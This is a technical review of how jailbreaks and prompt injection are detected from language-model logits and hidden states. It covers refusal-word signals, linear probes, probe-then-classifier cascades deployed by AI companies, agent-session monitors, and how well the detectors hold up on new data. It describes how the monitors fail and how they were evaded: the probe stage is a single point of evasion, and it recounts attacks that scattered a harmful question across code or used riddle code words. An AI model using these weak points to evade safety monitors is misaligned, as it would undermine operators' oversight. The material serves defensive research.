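Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding matrix assigns the vector (1, 0) to "Sorry", (−1, 0) to "Sure" and (0, 0.1) to "The". This example omits normalisation to keep the arithmetic simple. A jailbreak produces the state (−1, 3), and a harmless prompt produces (−1, 0).

| Prompt | State | Logit of "Sorry" | Logit of "Sure" | Logit of "The" |
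|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | (−1, 3) | −1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Harmless | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A detector that uses only the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure" can't separate these prompts, whatever its threshold. A classifier on all three logits can, by giving "The" a weight of 10 and the other two tokens a weight of zero. The jailbreak then scores 3 and the harmless prompt scores 0. A probe gets the same scores with a weight of 1 on the second number. A penalty on large weights would therefore limit the logit classifier's use of this difference much more than the probe's.

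Real unembedding matrices also have directions along which changes to the hidden state barely move the logits. In ten models, Xu replaced the part of the last hidden state that lay along the weakest 5% of directions. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. The most likely next tokens, such as "cup" and "glass", often differ along these directions. A detector that discards small logit differences as noise could therefore lose important information.

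A direction with almost no direct effect on the logits can still affect the output through the normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in Llama 2 7B that work this way. In the example, dividing each state by its root mean square gives (−0.45, 1.34) for the jailbreak and (−1.41, 0) for the harmless prompt. The probability of "Sure" is then 47% after the jailbreak and 77% after the harmless prompt. Free Jailbreak Detection uses this kind of drop in confidence to detect jailbreaks.

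Now suppose (−1, 3) and (−1, 0) are states from a middle layer, and a later layer sets the second number to zero. Both prompts then end with the state (−1, 0), so neither the logits nor a probe on that last state can separate them. A probe on the middle layer can still separate them, and so can a logit lens on the middle layer if the detector uses the token "The", but no list of refusal words would include that token.

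### Other layers and other positions

The last layer can contain information at the final prompt position that a middle layer lacks, because later attention steps can copy it from other tokens. For example, if the harmful request is at token 40 and attention first copies information about it to the final position in layer 20, a probe on that position will miss it at layer 10 but may catch it at the last layer. Combining both layers covers cases where only one of them contains the information.

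The final layer alone can be enough for detection on some benchmarks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, using only the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The same approach reached 83% and 84% on two other safety benchmarks. The classifiers had 12.6 million parameters. The paper leaves tests on earlier layers and against adaptive attackers to future work.

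Adding layers also doesn't guarantee better detection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.964 for linear probes on one layer and 0.956 for probes on three adjacent layers. Three layers contain at least as much information as one of them, but the probe has three times as many weights to fit. A better reason to combine layers is that they may miss different attacks, as Sentinel's did.

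A detector that reads only the final token position may also miss information held at other positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two prompts produce the same complete set of last-layer hidden states. The full set therefore preserves the harmful request, even if the detector cannot extract it from the final position.

In *Before the Last Token*, probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts caught about 95% of plain harmful requests on each of three models. When the same requests were inside jailbreak wrappers, the probes caught 72% on Llama 3.1 8B, 87% on Mistral 7B and 64% on OLMo 3 7B. Making the probes up to 16 times wider did not reliably help.

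In 279 of the missed jailbreaks across the three models, a program could locate the original request inside the wrapper. The probe flagged every one of these when applied to the request's own tokens. This evidence is limited because the probe also flagged at least one token in every harmless XSTest prompt. A detector that used the highest score at any position would therefore catch all 279 jailbreaks but also block all the harmless prompts.

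*Before the Last Token* therefore also tests a detector that follows the whole sequence of hidden states. It compresses each state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states. One learns from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. The score compares how well they explain a new sequence $z_1, \dots, z_T$:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\ln p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \ln p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\Big]$$

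The detector caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, while the final-position probes flagged 23% to 36% of the XSTest prompts. However, the test included no harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, so the detector may have responded to the wrapper rather than the request.

### Logits and refusal directions during the reply

Park and colleagues compared logits with hidden states while models were writing their replies. At each step $t$, they took the ten highest logits from a list of compliance words and the ten highest from a list of refusal words, and subtracted the averages:

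$$S_t = \bar u_t^{\,\text{comply}} - \bar u_t^{\,\text{refuse}}$$

One study tested Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma against GCG, DeepInception and a four-turn attack that builds up to the harmful request, with 60 harmful prompts for each of the 12 combinations of model and attack. For the hidden-state comparison, it used harmful and harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction halfway through each model, then measured how strongly that direction appeared at each step. If the refusal direction and the logit margin reflect the same process, the margin should fall as the direction gets stronger.

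The correlation over the first few steps was negative, as expected, in 10 of the 12 combinations. It was strong only on Llama, at −0.70 to −0.79. On Mistral and Gemma it ranged from −0.14 to −0.46. Both exceptions were on Qwen, which had the expected sign only for GCG. Park and colleagues attribute this to their fixed word list, which may not suit Qwen.

The next table shows how well each signal separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones, as an AUROC.

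| Signal | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin, first five tokens | 0.883 | 0.574 | 0.634 | 0.683 |
| Refusal direction, first five tokens | 0.861 | 0.588 | 0.770 | 0.793 |
| Trained probe, first five tokens | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.829 |
| Logit margin, whole reply | 0.943 | 0.551 | 0.684 | 0.796 |
| Refusal direction, whole reply | 0.874 | 0.728 | 0.905 | 0.797 |

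The logits did slightly better than the hidden states on Llama and worse on the other models. On Qwen, the refusal direction was hardly better than the logit margin over the first five tokens, while a trained probe did much better. The probe's advantage may come from training rather than from the hidden states. A classifier trained on all of Qwen's logits would help settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

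Park and colleagues also used the margin to stop replies in which refusal words outscored compliance words at none of the first five tokens. This rule cut the average attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped no replies to plain harmless questions. Refusal words must therefore have outscored compliance words at least once in the first five tokens on every such question, even though the model was about to help, so the margin evidently measures something besides a coming refusal. The rule also stopped 46% of replies to harmless requests inside attack wrappers. Adding a condition on the margin before the reply lowered this to 12.6%, but the attack success rate then fell by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5.

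### Detecting harm and predicting success

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) also compared signals on the same prompts, made by putting 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into the same five kinds of wrapper. They trained a classifier for each signal on 2,000 other prompts, labelled only as harmful or harmless. The refusal-word signal is a variant of HiddenDetect that uses word logits at every layer. The attention signals measure how strongly the final token attends to the operator's instructions or to a few trained tokens inserted beside them.

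The last column shows whether successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than failed ones.

| Signal | Harm, plain prompts | Harm, wrapped prompts | Success, wrapped harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal words, all layers | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Attention to the instructions | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Attention to the inserted tokens | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Llama Guard | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 |

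All the internal signals separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well, but successful jailbreaks scored lower than failed ones. At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts in a separate set, the detector based on the inserted tokens blocked 42.5% of failed jailbreaks and 14.8% of successful ones. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The internal signals did contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention features, using labels for whether each jailbreak had worked. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.930, and with an AUROC of 0.875 on a kind of wrapper missing from its training data. On this test, the training labels mattered more than the choice of internal signal. But only 27 of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts succeeded, and the comparison did not include a probe on ordinary hidden states.

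### Access, labels, cost and timing

If a detector's input contains enough information, the choice between methods depends largely on practical limits. Hidden-state classifiers need the most access to the model but very little extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates that a linear probe on 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

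The table gives the approximate number of extra multiplications for a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. It leaves out training and data movement.

| Method | Access | Labels or other preparation | Extra multiplications | Earliest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-word logits | logits of the chosen words | word list, prompts to set a threshold | almost none | before the reply |
| Classifier on all first-token logits | all logits | labelled prompts | 128,000 | before the reply |
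| Top probabilities of five tokens | 50 per token, or fewer with lower accuracy | labelled prompts from each attack family | very few | after four tokens |
| Logit margin during the reply | logits of the listed words | two word lists, a stopping rule | almost none | within the first five tokens |
| Logit lens with a word list | hidden states, unembedding matrix | word list, a few labelled prompts to choose layers | up to 525 million per layer | before the reply |
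| Tuned lens with a word list | hidden states, unembedding matrix | as above, plus unlabelled text to train the lens | up to 542 million per layer | before the reply |
| One-layer linear probe | hidden state at one position | labelled prompts | 4,096 | before the reply |
| Linear classifier on all 32 layers | hidden states at one position | labelled prompts | 131,000 | before the reply |
| Sequence model over the prompt | hidden states at every position | labelled prompts | 262,000 per prompt token | before the reply |
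| Separate 4-billion-parameter moderation model | text only | none if already trained | 4 billion per token | before or after the reply |

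## Hidden-state classifiers in deployed models

Probes take little compute, which makes them attractive to companies that run large models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has put probes into public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic ran a probe on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. According to the LessWrong post *Rogue AI Agents*, OpenAI's new monitoring system also uses classifiers on hidden states.

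The Anthropic and Google DeepMind probes each target one area of harm, whether or not the request uses a jailbreak. Anthropic's targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's targets cyberattacks.

### Passing suspicious cases to a larger classifier

Anthropic's earlier safeguard used a separate language model to check the text, which can add about 25% to the cost of running the main model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to detect prompts about biological weapons. They trained linear probes on a Claude model's hidden states, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The best probes did better than a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model, but worse than one that costs 9% as much.

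A probe of this quality would block too many harmless users if it acted alone, but it can decide which prompts need a closer look. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe clears every prompt below a threshold and passes the rest to a larger classifier. The average cost of checking a harmless prompt is then

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the probe, $C_2$ is the cost of the larger classifier, and $f$ is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. Suppose the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model and the larger classifier costs 25%. The first number is only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the true one confidential.

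| Share passed on | Cost of the probe | Cost of the larger classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.35% |
| 5.5% | 0.1% | 1.38% | 1.48% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Everything, with no probe | none | 25% | 25% |

When the probe passes 5.5% of prompts to the larger classifier, the system uses about a seventeenth of the compute needed to run that classifier on every prompt. The larger classifier still accounts for 93% of the system's compute, so reducing the probe's own compute would save little. A more accurate probe would save much more by passing on fewer harmless prompts.

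The 5.5% comes from Anthropic's later test on live traffic, in which the complete system flagged 0.05% of requests. Out of a million requests, the probe would send 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system would refuse 500. Nearly all of the probe's false alarms therefore use some extra computation but don't affect the user.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the larger classifier does not check prompts that the probe has cleared, so an attacker only has to evade the probe. Cunningham and colleagues point this out, but they did not test their probes against people trying to evade them.

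Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead of one. Prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold count as harmless, and those above the upper one count as attacks. Only those in between go to a larger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is prompted to judge them. This saves more computation, but the larger model can't correct false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

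Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. At the best setting, the probe sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash according to the paper's main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

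### A short harmful passage in a long prompt

Most of the research detectors described so far use the hidden state at the final prompt position. The company probes usually compute a score at every token and then combine the scores. The simplest way is to average them, but that fails when only a small share of a long prompt is harmful. Suppose harmless tokens score −2 and harmful ones score 4. If 50 tokens in a 100-token prompt are harmful, the average is 1. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −1.9997, almost the same as the −2 for a completely harmless prompt.

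Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million exceeded the threshold, independently of the others, a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance of causing a false alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues tried a compromise called an exponential moving average. It gives half the weight to the current token's score $s_t$ and half to the previous average:

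$$e_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}$$

The prompt's score is the highest value the moving average $e_t$ reaches. If all other tokens score zero, a single token with a score of 0.9 raises the average to only 0.45, but three in a row raise it to 0.79. This probe did much better than plain averaging, which was worse than even the smallest separate classifier. Another version added a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and used the hidden state there, so the model's attention gathered the relevant information. It performed about as well as the moving average, but processing the question required about 3% of the main model's computation.

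Kramár and colleagues studied these problems at a much larger scale. Their probes use one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and only the user's side of the conversation. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, then tested them on prompts padded with code from software projects. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last project.

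One of their probes gives each token a learned weight, so that important tokens count more in the average. This is not enough for such long prompts. Even if each of 50 harmful tokens had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they would make up only about 5% of the average in a 900,000-token prompt. The researchers therefore computed the weighted average separately for every run of ten tokens and took the highest:

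$$s = \max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. The scores in a harmful passage are now weighed only against those of the tokens immediately around it, and a single stray token is less likely to cause an alarm. The probe uses ten sets of weights in parallel.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
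|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

The ten-token version detects slightly fewer attacks but raises far fewer false alarms. Training on long prompts worked slightly better, but it cost 22 times as much because the hidden states no longer fit in the chips' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to improve programs, found another design that missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. However, AlphaEvolve used some long prompts to choose among its designs, so this result isn't a clean test of how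 well a probe trained on short prompts works on long ones.

The last column covers short prompts made by applying published jailbreaks to harmful requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro instead rewrote such requests as stories, the ten-token probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. These prompts were also short, so dilution in a long text cannot explain the misses.

### Watching the whole exchange

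Anthropic's newer system checks the reply as well as the prompt. The company's first version also did this, but with a separate classifier for each, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attacks that exploited the separation. In one, the attacker scattered the words of a harmful question across functions in a computer program and asked the model to put them together. In another, the attacker wrote a riddle in which "winter's breath" stood for hydrochloric acid, and the model answered in the same terms, so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the reply.

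A classifier that reads both the prompt and the reply can relate the reply to the prompt, and can catch attacks that are hard to recognise from the prompt alone but easier to recognise once the model starts to answer. Its detection rates are therefore not comparable with those of a detector that must decide before the first word of the reply. In tests on recorded attacks, Anthropic counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the reply, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

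Anthropic's probe combines the hidden states of all layers and produces a score at every token of the exchange. Each training exchange, however, has only one label. Suppose two conversations begin with the same innocent chemistry question, but only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

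The solution has two parts. During training, the probe averages its raw scores over the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed score $\bar z_t$. The loss then gives most weight to the tokens with the highest smoothed scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(\bar z_t),\,y\big) \qquad\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j}}$$

For three tokens with smoothed scores of −4, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. The probe can therefore rate the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with little effect on the loss. A single confident false alarm dominates the loss in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate because one alarm would cut off a real reply. In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number.

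Anthropic tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people it had invited to attack its models. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly matching a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, though. Its mistakes also overlapped less with those of the Haiku classifier than another language model's did, so averaging the two worked better than using either alone. The final system does this for every exchange that the probe passes on:

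$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The next table compares four systems that Anthropic asked outsiders to attack. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cost is relative to the first system.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Live requests refused | Cost |
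|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a large and convincing reduction in extra computation, from 23.7% for the first version to about 1%. The evidence for better protection is much weaker. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so finding only one could easily be luck.

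The reduction in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The paper compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the first published version, but Anthropic's later implementation of that version refused only 0.073% of requests. The two systems that read the whole exchange without a probe refused even fewer requests than the new one. The probe's clear benefit is similar protection for about an eighth of the third system's compute.

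### Long sessions with AI agents

An agent session may last for hours and alternate between reasoning, commands and new instructions from the user, so a single label for the whole session gives little information about where the harm occurred. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used labels for individual parts of a session to build a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. A language model divided more than 50,000 sessions into over a million short chunks and labelled each chunk. If a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the request is labelled harmful and the refusal harmless.

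The probe uses one layer and reduces each hidden state from 5,120 numbers to 64. It also keeps a running summary of 128 numbers, updated at every token. It learns from the data what to keep in this summary and for how long, whereas an exponential moving average always replaces half of the old value. According to Alfano and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's probe uses a weighted average over tokens with a decay.

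Training on chunk labels made the probe much better at finding harmful chunks. On a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%, a probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 for harmful requests, compared with 0.641 for the same kind of probe trained on one label per session. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 compared with 0.947.

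With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, the final probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3, a large language model acting as a judge, caught 72.7%. That gap overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. At the session level, the difference was smaller: the probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe falsely flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3, which judged whole sessions instead of monitoring each token.

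Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded; with it, only 0.56% would have succeeded without triggering an alarm by the end of the reply. But the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

With 64 users at once and each token held back until the probe had scored it, running the probe on the main model's chips cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but the system then needed five chips instead of four.

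An operator can avoid the wait by running the probe in the background, but the probe then can't stop a reply. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes on live models, supports both arrangements. For probes that can stop a reply, the operator can also choose whether text goes through or is held back when the probe doesn't return a result in time. This choice affects security, since Anthropic found in its own tests that software faults around a classifier can work as jailbreaks.

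## What the classifiers have learned, and whether it holds on new data

Most of the high scores for hidden-state classifiers come from tests that use prompts from the same sources as the training prompts. A classifier can do well on such a test without detecting harm. CLIP, which had no refusal training, nearly matched LLaVA's own logits on an image benchmark, and Sentinel may have learned little more than to recognise pleasant home scenes. Several researchers have since changed the source of the test prompts, their wording or the kind of attack to see how much accuracy remains.

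### Harm or familiar wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines on the last layer's hidden state at the last token, each on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues then tested some of them on datasets not used in training. In the table, the harmless training prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

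| Model | Harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

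The probe on the 70B model missed nearly every harmful prompt in AdvBench after training on ForbiddenQuestions. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench, like the harmless Alpaca data, consists largely of instructions. A classifier could separate the training data by telling questions from instructions, and would then label AdvBench prompts harmless. Training on a single harmful dataset makes such mistakes easy, so these results are probably close to a worst case. They also depend on a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones.

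Choosing another layer did not help much. On Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers caught 23.3% of AdvBench prompts using the first layer, 31.7% using a middle layer, and 41.7% using the last layer.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt while keeping its structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier that detects harm should label these cleaned prompts harmless. GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts so that they were no longer phrased like typical harmful requests. The next table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

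| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama classifier flagged about 79% of the cleaned prompts, which suggests that it relied heavily on phrasing. The cleaned prompts can be odd, though, because GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that sound or look like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Because the last column contains only harmless prompts, a classifier that called every reworded prompt harmless would score 100%. Testing the probe on harmful originals reworded in the same way would show whether it still flagged them.

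The classifiers also responded to individual words, and flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, so those datasets are easy to classify, but the probes may not rely on the same words.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could evidently detect harm that the probes missed on new datasets. But this comparison left out the cleaned prompts and XSTest, so the models' answers might also depend partly on trigger words.

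### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used much more varied training data: 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text such as office emails. The detector was a logistic regression on one hidden state, at the last token of the user's message. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the one left out. The table compares this with ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test prompts come from the same datasets.

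| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These results are much better than guessing, so the probes learned something that carries over to new data. But they are averages, and detection rates varied widely across datasets and models. With each dataset held out in turn, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, and 90.8% of AdvBench, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. The probe on Qwen3.5 2B caught none of InjecAgent, so an operator could hardly predict which new prompts a given probe would miss.

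Part of the problem is that a prompt's source dataset is easy to recognise. A classifier trained on the same Llama hidden states identified the source with 89.1% accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label these prompts by recognising their source. But accuracy also drops on datasets that mix the two. On one that is half malicious, it was 94.5% when the training data included part of that dataset and 69.1% when it did not.

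Fomin looked for the responsible features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, that are easier to interpret. If $w_j$ is the classifier's weight for feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature has a retention near 1 if it stays equally useful whichever dataset is left out. One feature's weight fell to 3% of its original value when one dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5, but removing all 14 lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Other features apparently took their place, so Fomin doesn't claim that these 14 cause the drop.

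Fomin erased the 16 directions in the hidden states that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. This lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points, though detection fell by 34 points on InjecAgent and rose by 21 on another set of injections. Erasing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the directions that predict the dataset seem to also carry information about the attack. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

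Reading more tokens does not solve the problem either. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested five probe designs on Llama 3.1 8B, including three that used the whole user message. The single-position probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar datasets, but on held-out datasets the five designs scored between 0.81 and 0.92.

A drop in performance on new data matters less if the alternatives are no better. Fomin tested the Llama probe only on held-out datasets and compared it with three text-only detectors.

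| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, low threshold | 71.2% | 69.7% | 6.8% |
| Probe, high threshold | 59.5% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama Guard | 28.9% | 97.4% | 3.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 48.5% | 36.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 60.0% | 85.8% | 4.4% |

At similar false positive rates, the probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard, but far fewer plain harmful requests. It was about as good as the judge on jailbreaks and took much less compute to run. The results are good reason for an operator to distrust accuracy measured on familiar data, but they don't show that a text-based detector would be better.

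### Harmful and harmless versions of the same request

Changing the training data can make it harder for a probe to rely on topic or phrasing. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) first measured how serious this reliance is, using 450 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request asks for harmful help and the other asks for help with legitimate work on the same topic. For example, deploying malware and analysing it after a break-in involve much the same vocabulary.

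The detectors, taken from five models, each used the difference between the average hidden states of 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. On other AdvBench prompts and harmless XSTest prompts, their AUROC was at least 0.996. On the main set of 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, the detectors caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in this set, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The Llama detector flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. False alarms on XSTest stayed low, so testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem.

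The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but a single threshold may still fail to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, if one pair scores 5 and 4 and another scores 3 and 2, the harmful request scores higher in both, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one that scored 4.

When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs instead, they could tell the two kinds of request apart on all three models tested. The hidden states therefore contained the distinction, but the detectors had not learned to use it from their original training data.

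A similar change helped in detecting prompt injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms on harmless look-alikes from 44% to 2% in applications included in that data, and from 29% to 12% in new applications.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built matched pairs on a much larger scale. In one pair, the harmful request is about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless one replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Their jailbreak data includes a control that many earlier jailbreak tests lacked. They put both requests from a pair in the same wrapper, chosen from 261, so the wrapper doesn't reveal the label.

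They trained probes on 20 base models with up to a million labels, and measured the error as 1 minus the AUROC. With a million labels, the error fell steadily as models grew. With $N$ as the number of parameters in billions, it followed

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ differ by task and model family. The formula fitted all six tasks on Qwen2.5, including jailbreaks. Surface patterns alone would not easily explain this improvement, because the text is the same for every model.

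With fewer labels, the error is higher. For $D$ labels, Wu and Wei use

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

They worked this out in most detail for judging whether factual statements are true, using Anthropic's type of probe, which reads every layer and token. On Qwen2.5, the constants were $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3{,}400$. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with 100,000. A probe that read only the last token at one layer needed fewer labels to approach its best performance, but the all-layer probe overtook it when labels were plentiful. The constants for jailbreaks will differ, but the common training sets of one or two thousand prompts may be far too small for hard cases.

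The training and test pairs came from the same process, so these results don't show how well the probes would work on data from another source. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested on held-out datasets. They added a short instruction after the user's message to classify it, and used the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The instruction runs on a temporary copy of the model's stored computation and does not affect the reply.

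Asking whether the message was malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where one point is 0.01. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked nearly as well on Llama and Gemma, and slightly better on Qwen. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean made no difference on Llama. The instruction also helped probes that combine many token positions, by 0.4 to 4.5 points on average. The improvement seems to come from preparing the model to classify. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harm itself.

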